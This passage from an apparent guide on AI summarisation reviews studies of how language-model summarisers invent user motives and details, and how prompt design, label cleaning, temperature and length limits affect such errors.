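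A description matched the task if completing either one would also complete the other. "Buy the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" and "buy a train ticket to Edinburgh" match only partly, because buying a later ticket would complete the second but not the first.

| | Web | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Description matched the original task | 80% | 76% |
| Description matched it partly | 13% | 22% |
| The two readers' descriptions matched each other | 81% | 94% |

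The 80% and 76% are the rates at which people's descriptions matched the original task, but *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) cites them as the rates at which the descriptions matched each other. The difference matters on phones, where people agreed with each other much more often than they were right.

In one web session, the user picked a truck that was both the cheapest on the list and the only one with 12-inch wheels. Two readers wrote that the user wanted the cheapest truck, but the task had been to book one with 12-inch wheels. Nothing the user did beforehand pointed to the wheels, and price is a more common reason for choosing a truck. When two people check a summary and agree about an unstated goal, their agreement shows that the guess is a natural one, but not that it is correct.

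Most of the readers' mismatches were mild. The readers tended to describe the goal too generally, often because the recording contained no evidence of the missing detail. For instance, if the task was to turn on the Wi-Fi and it was already on, the user only opened the settings, so the readers wrote that the user wanted to see the settings.

The sample is small, and real sessions are probably harder. Berkovitch and colleagues left out flawed recordings, such as those in which the user didn't complete the task, and each web session stayed on one site. Real users switch between tasks and change their minds. The study also didn't measure motives, because participants followed written tasks that specified what to do but not why.

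The researchers gave the same job to GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which matched the web tasks in 44% and 58% of cases. Both models, now old, sometimes included details that the user could only have learned after starting the task. For example, if a user looking for recent news about Apple's stock opened a particular article, the model might report that the user had set out to read that article.

### How Clio asks about the request

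Users normally tell an AI assistant what they want, so a summariser has less to guess. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that takes advantage of this. Anthropic built Clio to learn what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers a question about each conversation. Software then groups similar answers, and a larger model writes a title and description for each group. For general research, analysts see only the groups.

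The first step is a summariser, and several parts of its prompt and settings bear on inferred intent:

- **The question.** For most purposes it is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?", which asks for neither a goal nor a motive.
- **A pre-written opening.** The software starts the answer with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to", and the model continues from there. The next word is almost certain to be a verb such as "create" or "explain", so the sentence begins with an action and not with a description of the user.
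- **An instruction about motives.** The model should "assume neither good nor bad faith".
- **A length limit.** The answer can have at most two sentences, which leaves little room for a closing comment.
- **Sample answers.** There are three, including one about a user who asked how to make anthrax and met with a refusal. None of them gives the user's reason.
- **A temperature of 0.2.** This low setting makes the model strongly favour its most probable next word.

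The instruction to assume neither good nor bad faith matters because Anthropic also uses Clio to look for misuse. A summariser that assumed bad faith would report a novelist's question about poisons as planning for a murder, and one that assumed good faith might say the user was writing a novel when the user had never mentioned one.

Tamkin and colleagues include six sample summaries of conversations from WildChat, a public collection. In one conversation, the user pasted in a multiple-choice question about the American colonists' disputes with England, marked "(1 Point)". The user was probably taking a quiz, and may have been cheating, revising or checking an answer key. The summary mentions only a request to answer multiple-choice questions about the colonies.

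None of the six summaries attributes a motive to the user, but two get the request slightly wrong. In one case, a user wanted a caption for a reel (a short video) titled "Why Your Local Small Business Should Be Using Video Marketing", and the summary described the reel as being about the benefits of "digital marketing" for small businesses. Digital marketing also includes email and search advertising, so the summary made the topic broader, much as changing "many gyms" to "gyms" does. The change did no harm in Clio, which correctly put the conversation in a group about social-media captions. But a colleague writing the caption from that summary would write about the wrong subject.

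In the other, a user asked for a few concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". The summary's version of the request lists time, money, rights and several other concepts, none of which are in the user's message. They probably come from the assistant's reply. As with the Apple article, the summary treats something that came later as part of what the user wanted. A prompt can guard against this by giving the request and the answer separate headings, as the tight gym prompt does.

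### What the review of 200 summaries measured

Anthropic had raters compare 200 conversations with their summaries and judge whether each summary was accurate. Half the conversations were a random sample, and Anthropic's safety software had flagged the other half as potentially harmful. The raters judged 96% of the summaries accurate overall, with 93% in the random half and 98% in the flagged half. The 93% figure is the better guide to ordinary use, and its 95% interval is about 86% to 97%.

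The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests, and tended to keep the more harmful ones. The prompt may contribute to this, because it limits the summary to a single "overall request" in at most two sentences and states that being specific about harmful conversations is necessary for monitoring. A team that needs every request could ask for a list instead.

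The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often summaries contain invented content. Each summary received one verdict covering both omissions and additions, and the paper doesn't count unsupported claims separately. A reasonable rater might also have accepted "digital marketing".

The review also doesn't show which part of the prompt helped. Tamkin and colleagues don't report changing the opening, the instruction about faith, the length limit or the temperature one at a time. They also tested the system on two larger sets of artificial conversations. It assigned 94% of 19,476 conversations on ordinary subjects to the correct one of 20 broad categories, and 84% of 19,488 on harmful or unethical subjects to the correct one of 18. Both tests check only the topic, so a summary with an invented motive could still be put in the right category.

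Clio's settings are sensible, and as a whole they worked well for one purpose. Tamkin and colleagues don't suggest that the design can do more than that, and they list the inability to determine a user's intentions as a fundamental limitation.

### Anthropic Insights and harder questions

Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and opened it to some outside researchers. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI-evaluation non-profit METR each wrote their own questions, and Claude answered them for roughly 250,000 conversations per group. The researchers received only the resulting categories and the share of conversations in each.

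The prompts are much the same as in 2024, but some of the questions cover more than what the user requested. For example, the Oxford group studies how people feel while using Claude. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question calls for a judgement about every conversation, Claude will make one even when a conversation contains little evidence for it. In a made-up example, Claude is asked what each user thinks of running. One user has only asked for book recommendations, and Claude answers that this user dislikes running, because an interest in books suggests a preference for sitting still.

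This is the same problem as asking why the gym user is leaving. Anthropic recommends allowing "n/a" as an answer, or first using a separate classifier to pick out the conversations the question applies to. Neither document measures how much these steps help. Models in the study by Belem and colleagues often ignored an option similar to "n/a", so the classifier may be safer if it is accurate.

The appendix also limits what the 2024 accuracy figures can support. They cover questions about a conversation's topic, and the original paper didn't validate questions about a user's emotional state or the model's behaviour. It would therefore be wrong to cite the 96% as evidence that a summariser can report users' feelings or motives. (Guesses about users' personal traits, which a later section covers, raise the same difficulty.)

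These mistakes are hard to notice in Insights because the researchers can't read the conversations. In the pilot, they first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on real Claude conversations, which are less casual. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had produced misleading descriptions.

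A team can check such a question in a few ways before relying on it. METR wanted Claude to estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, so it compared Claude's estimates with known times from an earlier study of software developers and found a correlation. For a study of about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025, Anthropic revised its definitions and prompts on WildChat until people and Claude agreed on more than 80% of the labels, which still allows disagreement on almost one in five. When the label is a motive, a person and a model may also agree only because they make the same natural guess, as with the two readers in the truck example.

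### A place for guesses that nobody reads

Some products receive no request, so they have to infer what the user wanted. For example, a phone assistant may have to infer its owner's goal from the screens they tap through in a travel app. Cohen and colleagues at Google designed a two-stage method for doing this with models small enough to run on the phone.

In the first stage, a small model summarises each screen and what the user did there. It also sees the screens just before and after, which help it to interpret the action. Cohen and Halpern (2026), in *Small models, big results*, a blog post about the paper, give the three questions that the model answers:

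1. What is the relevant screen context?
2. What did the user just do?
3. "Speculate. What is the user trying to accomplish with this interaction?"

The software deletes the answer to the third question. In the second stage, another model reads the remaining answers for all the screens and writes a sentence or so stating what the user intended.

The researchers asked for a guess and then discarded it because simpler prompts had worked poorly. When asked for concise summaries, the model left out crucial details. Asking for comprehensive summaries that included the user's intent led to too much speculation, which could mislead the second model. The model tended to interpret the user's behaviour whether or not anyone wanted it to, so the researchers had it put its interpretations in a labelled section that software could remove.

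The questions in the blog post are a better starting point for copying the method than the screen-summary prompt printed in the paper. In that prompt, the user's intent is part of a request for a single list, so there is no separate field to delete.

### How complete answers taught the model to invent

The second model needed training, so Cohen and colleagues used recordings like those in the study by Berkovitch and colleagues. The written task served as the correct answer, or label. At first the trained model added details that weren't in the screen summaries.

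The cause was a mismatch between the summaries and the labels. Suppose the task was to book a non-stop flight to London, and the first model's summaries didn't mention that the user had ticked "non-stop". The second model is then trained on summaries without that detail and a correct label that includes it, so it learns to add plausible details, as older summarisers learned to do from the BBC introductions in XSum.

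To fix this, Cohen and colleagues cleaned the labels. They gave a large language model the screen summaries and the original label, and had it list which facts in the label appeared in the summaries and which did not. It then rewrote the label without the unsupported facts. In the example, the label would become "book a flight to London", and the second model would no longer learn to add "non-stop".

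A separate round of cleaning aimed to remove users' motives from the labels. One of the two collections, AndroidControl, includes instructions such as "I'm hungry, order an olive pizza from DoorDash". No screen in a delivery app shows that the user is hungry, so a model trained on this label would learn to invent motives. The researchers had a model reduce such instructions to the requested action. When people checked 100 of the cleaned labels, they still changed about 30% of them.

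A company could easily make the same mistake with its own records. If it trains a model to summarise written support chats using notes by agents who also spoke to the customers by phone, the notes will contain reasons that aren't in the chats. The model would learn to include a reason, and would make one up for customers who never called.

### What each part of the method contributed

The researchers removed one part of the method at a time and tested each version on the web recordings, using the small model Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B:

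| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.814 | 0.746 |
| Labels not cleaned | 0.756 | 0.773 |
| Free-form screen summaries | 0.791 | 0.737 |
| No neighbouring screens | 0.794 | 0.698 |
| Second model not trained | 0.719 | 0.802 |

*Bi-Fact* (Caduri, 2025) describes the method used to produce the scores. A language model splits the predicted intent and the original task into single facts and compares them in both directions. Precision and recall here measure agreement with the task, not with the screens, so a detail the user saw on a screen counts as an error if the task doesn't include it.

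The scoring is also imperfect. Caduri found that it agreed only moderately with people on whether two descriptions match (0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though it did better than the other measures tested. Cohen and colleagues repeated the scoring and found a standard deviation of 0.016, so a gap of two or three hundredths between versions could be chance.

Label cleaning passes that test. It reduced the share of predicted facts that were wrong by this measure from 24.4% to 18.6%, or by about a quarter. Only the labels changed between the two versions, so this is better evidence that training examples can teach a model to invent content than the comparison of XSum with another news collection. Cleaned labels are shorter, so part of the improvement may come from the model writing less. Recall fell by 0.027, which is within the range of chance, but a drop is expected because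 the model also stopped adding some details that it had guessed correctly.

The evidence that the discarded field helps is much weaker. The version with free-form summaries scored 0.023 lower on precision and 0.009 lower on recall, and both gaps could be due to chance. That version also dropped the whole three-part format, including the separate parts for the screen and the action. Cohen and Halpern write that dropping the guesses improves performance, but neither the post nor the paper gives a figure for that step alone.

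The untrained second model had the lowest precision and the highest recall. Its prompt included an instruction in capital letters not to introduce any new information. It wrote longer answers, which captured more of the task but also included more that was irrelevant or wrong. The scores don't separate irrelevant facts from invented ones, so they don't measure how well the model followed that instruction.

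### Invented facts that remained

Cohen and colleagues also traced where the full method's errors arose. The second model invented about 8% of the facts in the final statements, with no basis in the screen summaries. The researchers credit label cleaning for this low rate, but they don't give the rate without cleaning, so it is unknown how much cleaning reduced invention.

Of the remaining facts, 20% were in the screen summaries but not in the original task. Some were true but irrelevant, and others were mistakes that the first model had made. (Together the two figures imply a precision of about 74%, not the 81% in the table. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may come from how the researchers averaged the scores.)

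The 8% therefore doesn't include everything that the screens fail to support. When the researchers examined 20 results by hand, they found hallucinations in four, such as a false claim that the user had selected an item. In six, the method had misread the screen or the user's action. Omissions were more common, with six results lacking details that the screen summaries had missed and eight lacking details that the second model had dropped. Some results had more than one fault.

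The larger analysis shows the same loss. The screen summaries missed 16% of the facts in the original tasks, and the second model then dropped 18% of the remaining facts. In the experiment by Asgari and colleagues, GPT-4 also lost information when it wrote clinical notes from extracted facts. Each extra stage can lose more information, which later stages can't recover without going back to the source.

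### Was the method worth the trouble?

The two-stage method clearly improved a small model's results. The model scored 0.758 on precision and 0.647 on recall when it read all the web screens at once and reasoned step by step. The full two-stage method raised these scores to 0.814 and 0.746. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, scored 0.773 and 0.745 with the step-by-step prompt. On the phone recordings, the small model gained less. Its precision rose from 0.628 to 0.664, and Gemini 1.5 Pro still had clearly better recall.

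Some of the apparent errors on phones were faults in the labels. One task, for example, was to delete all emails from a certain sender, but there weren't any, so the recording didn't show what the user wanted to delete. For 100 phone sessions, the researchers had experts write new descriptions based on what the recordings showed. When measured against these descriptions, the full method's precision rose from 0.639 to 0.714 and its recall from 0.655 to 0.762. A team that scores summaries against reference answers should therefore check that the source supports those answers, or it will penalise a model for leaving out details that the source doesn't contain.

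The method costs two to three times as much to run as simpler ways of using the small model, because it makes a separate call for each screen. It was still far cheaper than using Gemini 1.5 Pro, which cost more than 30 times as much per token. These models are now old, and today's small models may need less help.

Splitting the task doesn't by itself improve a model's precision. When Gemini 1.5 Pro used the two stages without any training, its precision on the web recordings fell from 0.761 to 0.700, while its recall rose from 0.740 to 0.859. A team that can't train a model shouldn't expect the gains in the table.

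It can still borrow the separate field for guesses. For the gym conversation, the prompt could ask for these three items:

A summary can state what the user asked the assistant for, then give the reason separately, in the user's own words or as "not stated". It can label any other idea about why the user asked as a guess and include the evidence for it.

A support agent needs only the first two fields, so the software can delete the third, the guess, before the agent sees the summary. It should also delete the guess if another model will process the summary, because that model may treat the guess as a fact. A team that studies cancellations could keep the guesses, as long as it counts them separately from stated reasons.

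Asking for a guess may make the model speculate more in the other two fields as well. Cohen and colleagues' results don't rule this out. The team can check by running the prompt with and without the third item on the same conversations and comparing the number of unsupported reasons in the first two fields.

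## Choosing the temperature

Clio's summariser runs at a temperature of 0.2. Developers often choose a low setting like this to reduce invented content. A lower temperature removes some inventions but leaves others in place, and it can make those more frequent.

### What the setting does to one word

Before each new token, the model gives every possible token a score. The software turns these scores into probabilities, and each token's probability is proportional to

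exp(score / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature. Dividing each result by the total for all the tokens makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model summarising the gym message has written "The user asked how to cancel the membership" and has only three ways to continue. The word "because" scores 2.0 and leads to an unsupported reason. A full stop scores 1.0 and "and" scores 0.5, and both lead to faithful summaries. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, so "because" has a probability of 7.39 ÷ 11.76, or 0.63. At 0.2, dividing by the temperature turns the scores into 10, 5 and 2.5, and the probability of "because" rises to 0.99.

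If "because" and the full stop swap scores, lowering the temperature makes "because" less likely instead of more likely. Its probability falls from 0.23 at a temperature of 1 to less than 0.01 at 0.2.

The temperature changes how much more probable the top-ranked token is than the others, but not which token ranks first. A token that scores one point more than another is 2.7 times as probable at a temperature of 1, and 148 times as probable at 0.2. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

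A low temperature can also make a minority invention more common. This happens when several faithful continuations share the probability between them, as in the last row of this table:

| Scores for "because", full stop, "and" | Probability of "because" at *T* = 1 | At *T* = 0.2 | At *T* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1.0, 2.0, 0.5 | 0.23 | under 0.01 | 0 |
| 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 1 |

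With the scores in the last row, most summaries at a temperature of 1 would be faithful, but every summary at 0 would give the unsupported reason.

Low temperatures work best against rare errors, which add up over a long text. If a wrong token has a 1% chance of appearing at each of 100 steps, the chance of at least one is 63%. If the only alternative at each step is a correct token, a temperature of 0.2 cuts the risk to about one in ten billion per step.

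A stray digit or an odd name is probably a slip of this kind. An invented motive or family relationship is more likely to be the model's first choice, because it fits the typical story. In that case, lowering the temperature would make the model more likely to write "their son Johnny".

### Roig's test of 35 models

The largest test of temperature, Roig's *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), used questions about documents. It covered 35 models with downloadable weights, from 1 billion to 480 billion parameters, including models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families.

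Roig's software filled a database with made-up facts and used templates to turn them into documents. The database held the correct answers, so the software could mark the models' answers without a judge model. Some questions asked for a fact from one document, and others required the model to combine facts from several. A third group asked about something that appeared in none of the documents, or about a detail that a particular document lacked. The fabrication rate is the error rate on this third group.

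Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1). All 35 models answered questions on about 32,000 tokens of documents. Of these, 26 also answered questions on 128,000 tokens, and 11 on 200,000. The study used 172 billion tokens in total.

The temperature comparison covers 90 combinations of model, document length and type of hardware:

| Measure | Combinations where 0 was best | Combinations where a higher setting was best |
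|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Finding a fact in one document | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Avoiding fabrication | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |

Roig overstates the result in concluding that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for the majority of models. The 53% is a share of combinations, and a single model can account for several of them. A temperature of 0 was also compared with three higher settings at once. If temperature made no difference, each setting would come first in about a quarter of the 90 combinations, or 22 or 23. A temperature of 0 came first in 42, nearly twice as many, and the paper doesn't show how the other 48 were divided among the three higher settings. The result does show that 0 isn't reliably the best choice for avoiding fabrication.

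The differences were also small. At the shortest length, a model's overall accuracy was typically about two percentage points higher at its best temperature than at its worst, while the best model was more than 70 points more accurate than the worst.

Roig reports each model's fabrication rate at the temperature where it was most accurate, and its lowest fabrication rate at any temperature. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the two rates differed by less than one percentage point for 28 of the 35 models. The largest gap was 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B, which fabricated answers to 49.5% of the questions even at its best. Some models did better at low temperatures. For example, with 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate rose from 7.7% at a temperature of 0 to 9.8% at 1.

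Temperature mattered even less with the longest documents, of 200,000 tokens, where most models' accuracy varied by less than two points between settings. Length had a much larger effect. GLM 4.6's lowest fabrication rate was 7% at 32,000 tokens and almost 70% at 200,000. Belem and colleagues had found that adding documents barely changed the error rate, but their largest sets had only about 7,500 words, compared with roughly 24,000 words in 32,000 tokens.

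Roig tested question answering, not summarising, and warns that temperature may affect summaries differently. The results are most relevant to summarisers with fixed fields such as "Reason for contact", because each field works like a question. Roig did not test closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini.

### Repeatable output and endless loops

The clearest benefit of a low temperature is that the same source produces nearly the same summary each time. This makes it easier to find out why a summary went wrong or to see the effect of a prompt change. But a claim isn't more reliable because it appears in every run. If the model's first choice is an invented claim, such as that the user is leaving because they moved, ten runs at a temperature of 0 will probably all include it.

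Even at a temperature of 0, the output can vary. Tiny rounding differences in the calculation can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first, and all the text after it may then differ. Roig ran one Qwen model at 0 on two servers of the same type, and its fabrication rates were 24.0% and 21.6%. That gap is larger than the effect of temperature on most of the models.

The main cost is that the model may repeat itself without end. Once a text starts to repeat, another repetition can become the most probable continuation. A model that always takes the most probable token then can't escape, whereas random sampling may break the pattern. Roig detected these loops by counting answers that reached the maximum length before they finished:

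| Share of answers that looped | *T* = 0 | *T* = 0.4 | *T* = 0.7 | *T* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200,000 tokens | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

GLM 4.7 looped 48 times as often at temperature 0 as at temperature 1, the largest ratio in the study. That is about 26 loops per 1,000 answers, compared with fewer than one.

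At 32,000 tokens, most models rarely looped at any temperature, so a team summarising short support chats need not worry much about loops. Loops are also much easier to catch than invented content. Software can detect when a summary has hit the length limit and rerun it at a higher temperature, but there is no such simple sign of an invented reason.

### Tests with other tasks

Two studies of newer models found that temperature had almost no effect when the models answered from memory. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked difficult questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and a judge model looked up the source to check that it existed and supported the claim.

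The two models' average hallucination rates barely changed with temperature. GLM-4.7's was 77.1% at a temperature of 0, 77.2% at 0.6 and 77.5% at 1, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 60.0% at 0 and 59.6% at 1. The rates varied more within single subjects, but not in a consistent direction. On legal questions, for example, GLM-4.7's rate was 67.7% at 0, 64.6% at 0.6 and 69.4% at 1. The rates are this high because the questions concern obscure facts, so they don't measure how often these models invent content in summaries.

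*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 for four open models on 1,094 knowledge questions. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for every model, which could easily be chance.

The model had no source text to keep to in either test. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), which Fan and colleagues cite, came closer to testing a model with one. The researchers wrote 300 short medical cases, each with one made-up detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist. Six models responded to the cases under three conditions: standard settings, a temperature of 0, and a prompt designed to reduce hallucinations. The researchers counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the false detail.

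Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference, while the prompt cut the average rate from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six models, the prompt cut the rate from 53% to 23%. The temperature result fits the formula, because when a model treats the planted detail as real, its most probable continuation will usually elaborate on that detail. This error differs slightly from invention in a summary. A faithful summary would repeat the made-up test, since the source mentions it, but wouldn't explain what the test measures.

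In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026) measured how closely answers to health questions matched the passages supplied with the questions. Software broke each answer and passage into simple facts and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. The four models tested were small and are now old.

For three models, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the similarity score by at most about 0.03. The score for the fourth, Falcon-7B, fell from 0.65 to 0.52 on one set of questions and from 0.56 to 0.46 on the other. Falcon-7B was also the weakest model at a temperature of 0. A weak model may assign more probability to poor continuations, so it would sample them more often at a high temperature.

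All four models scored lowest at a temperature of 1 on both sets of questions. The best setting was 0.3 or 0.7 in seven of the eight comparisons and 0 in the other. A moderately low temperature therefore did no harm here, although the score measures similarity and doesn't count invented facts.

### Rewriting and summarising

The résumé experiment by Indukuri and Agrawal is closer to summarising, because the model had to rewrite a source without adding to it. GPT-4.1-nano rewrote 25 résumés at four temperatures, first without safeguards and then with a full set of rules and checks:

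| Detected errors per résumé | *T* = 0 | *T* = 0.3 | *T* = 0.7 | *T* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 2.48 | 2.12 | 1.72 | 1.80 |
| All safeguards | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

As the temperature rose, errors became somewhat less common without safeguards and more common with them. The formula could explain both trends. The job adverts asked for skills that the candidates lacked, so without safeguards an invented skill was often the likely continuation, and a low temperature would favour it. The safeguards made such inventions unlikely, so a low temperature would help keep them out.

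The experiment is too small to confirm this. Without safeguards, the standard deviation was larger than the average at every temperature, so a few résumés with many errors could have produced the trend. With safeguards, the rates correspond to only three errors at a temperature of 0 and six at 1. Errors involving technologies too new for the job rose from one to four. One rewrite at a temperature of 1 gave a bank analyst experience with "vector databases" in a job that ended in 2019.

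There is less evidence from summaries themselves. Liu and colleagues repeated part of their comparison at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7, and people still judged the human summaries more faithful than those by 2026 models. This doesn't show whether temperature changed the amount of invented content. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) recommends 0.1 because it gave the best ROUGE scores, but those are a poor guide to faithfulness.

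The strongest evidence for a low temperature is still Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that it reduced overbroad conclusions in science summaries. That reduction may be largely a matter of tense. If a model usually gives the source's past tense the highest probability, a low temperature would prevent occasional switches to the present. It wouldn't prevent the model from adding an unsupported reason that already has the highest probability.

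### Models that restrict the setting

In early 2026, Fan and colleagues reported that they couldn't set the temperature for the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 models they tested. They left Gemini 3 at its default of 1.0 because Google strongly recommended it. Google warned that lower settings could cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning.

Google's warning is about the same fault Roig found in open models. A short summary is easier to write than a mathematical proof, but a reasoning model may write many intermediate steps before either, which gives it more chances to loop.

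This guidance applies to models from late 2025. Newer versions may have different rules, so anyone setting up a summariser should check the documentation for the exact model. Chat apps often hide the temperature setting, so a team that needs to control it will usually have to use the model's programming interface. Peters and Chin-Yee note that people widely assume ChatGPT uses a temperature of 0.7, but that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the figure.

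### Choosing a setting and testing it

The evidence doesn't point to one best value, but it supports a few starting points:

- **If the maker fixes the temperature or advises against changing it,** keep the default.
- **For short sources and a model that allows the choice,** start between 0 and 0.3. The summaries will be more repeatable, and there may be fewer slips.
- **For sources of 100,000 tokens or more,** try 0.4 to 0.7, and have the software flag any summary that reaches the length limit.

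If a summariser keeps inventing reasons, it makes more sense to change the prompt first, as the results from Omar and colleagues suggest.

A team can test whether a lower temperature is likely to remove an invented claim by summarising the same source ten times at a temperature of 1, or at the default if the model doesn't allow that. If the claim appears in eight or nine of the summaries, it is probably the model's most likely output, and a lower temperature will keep it. If it appears only once, a lower temperature will probably remove it. If the result is in between, a lower temperature could either keep or remove the claim, as with the invention in the table that had a probability of 0.38.

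To choose a setting for regular use, a team needs a larger comparison:

1. Take about 200 real sources and summarise each one at both temperatures, with the same model and prompt.
2. Mix up the summaries so that the people checking them don't know which setting produced which.
3. Mark each summary as faulty if it contains at least one invented claim.
4. Set aside the sources where both summaries are faulty or both are sound, and count the rest.

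Suppose 16 sources remain, and the higher temperature produced the faulty summary for 12 of them. If the settings were equally good, each of the 16 would be like a coin toss. A split of 12 to 4 or wider, in either direction, would happen about 8% of the time, so this result is weak evidence for the lower setting. A split of 13 to 3 or wider would happen only about 2% of the time. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, which *Blind Men and the Elephant* also uses. It is usually more sensitive than comparing two separate error rates, because both settings are tested on the same difficult sources.

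## Limiting the length

A shorter summary contains fewer claims, so it is less likely to include an invented one. If each claim has a 2% chance of being invented, independently of the others, then by the formula in the section on measurement, a summary with 3 claims has a 6% chance of containing an invention, and one with 15 claims has a 26% chance.

With a length limit, the summariser still invents one claim in 50. Five 3-claim summaries contain, on average, as many invented claims as one 15-claim summary, so the limit does not help a reader who needs all 15 claims.

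The benefit also shrinks if errors cluster in certain sources. Suppose a tenth of the sources are confusing, and the summariser invents 20% of its claims about those but makes no mistakes on the rest. The average error rate is still 2%, but cutting summaries from 15 claims to 3 lowers the share of summaries with an error only from about 10% to 5%, because even a short summary of a confusing source often contains one.

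Within a single text, errors may be close to independent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring facts in biographies that GPT-4o wrote from memory, and almost none between errors in facts further apart (*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*). This correlation would lower the 26% to about 24%. But the researchers measured each error against the average for its own text, so the result doesn't show how much error rates differ between sources.

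### Does the rate per claim change too?

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changed only the requested length. The share of false facts rose from 5.5% at 100 words to 9.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it rose from 1.9% to 3.1%.

They then looked for the cause. Early mistakes barely spread. When the researchers planted an error in the first sentence of a biography, the rest was no less accurate. The amount of text already written made little difference either. A 200-word section on someone's career was 92.5% accurate after 100 words about their early life, and 92.3% after about 400.

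GPT-4o was less accurate when it had to write more on one topic. Its accuracy was 86.0% when it wrote 400 words on either a person's early life or their career, and 88.3% when it split the 400 words between them. The researchers conclude that the model runs out of well-learned facts and continues with less certain ones, which they call "facts exhaustion". These rates are for writing from memory and don't carry over to summaries, but a summary can also use up the facts in its source.

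Limiting length can also make errors more likely. *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, reports that most models gave more false information when told to answer concisely. Judge models tend to prefer long answers, but a manual check of 100 verdicts found no sign that this preference explained the result. Perhaps a short answer leaves no room to correct a false assumption in the question, but a summary seldom has to make such corrections.

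In one experiment, a length limit seemed to make summaries more accurate. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) had models summarise 100 short Arabic texts, first with no length limit and then in at most 50 words. Five judge models rated 7.2% of the unlimited summaries inaccurate, compared with 5.0% of the limited ones. The paper presents this as a 30% improvement but acknowledges that shorter texts have fewer chances for error.

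The paper's own tables undermine the result. For the five summarisers that took part in both conditions, the rate fell from 7.3% to 5.0%, but the whole drop came from one judge, Llama 3.1 70B, whose flagging rate fell from 13.4% to 2.2%. The other four judges together flagged 5.75% of the summaries in both conditions. The paper's argument that the effect can't be purely statistical also rests on an error. It says a model called Jais did worse under the limit, but Jais wrote no summaries under the limit, and the figures quoted for it are its verdicts as a judge.

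### Late errors in long summaries

*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of length and position. The researchers had four models summarise Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. For each article length, they asked for short summaries of 100 to 200 words and long ones, which ranged from about 200 words for the shortest articles to 2,000 for the longest.

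Software split every sentence into small facts and scored how strongly the article supported each one, from 0 to 1. The researchers then divided each summary into five equal parts. This table averages their scores over the eight article lengths:

| Model | Short: first fifth to last | Long: first fifth to last | Short: whole summary | Long: whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 to 0.68 | 0.74 to 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
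| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 to 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.82 to 0.73 | 0.81 to 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.81 to 0.76 | 0.80 to 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

(These are support scores, so 0.69 doesn't mean that 31% of the facts were invented. The figures come from the paper's appendix, because its main text prints GPT-4o mini's scores for long summaries under Llama's name.)

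Three of the models were least faithful at the end of their summaries, as Belem and colleagues had found with sets of documents. Yang and colleagues describe the problem as worse in long summaries. For those three models, the last fifth does score lower in long summaries than in short ones. But for GPT-4o mini and Llama the first fifth does too, and the drop from start to end is about as large in short summaries as in long ones. A length limit therefore makes the weak ending come earlier but doesn't remove it.

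The effect of length on the faithfulness of the whole summary depends on the model. Among four models that are now old, longer summaries were less faithful for GPT-4o mini and Llama, about the same for Qwen and slightly more faithful for Mistral. When GPT-4 judged Llama's long summaries by a different method, the scores ranged from 79% to 87% and showed no trend as the requested length increased.

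The scoring may exaggerate the late decline. It compares each fact with one piece of the article at a time, so a closing sentence that draws on several passages can get a low score even if the article supports it.

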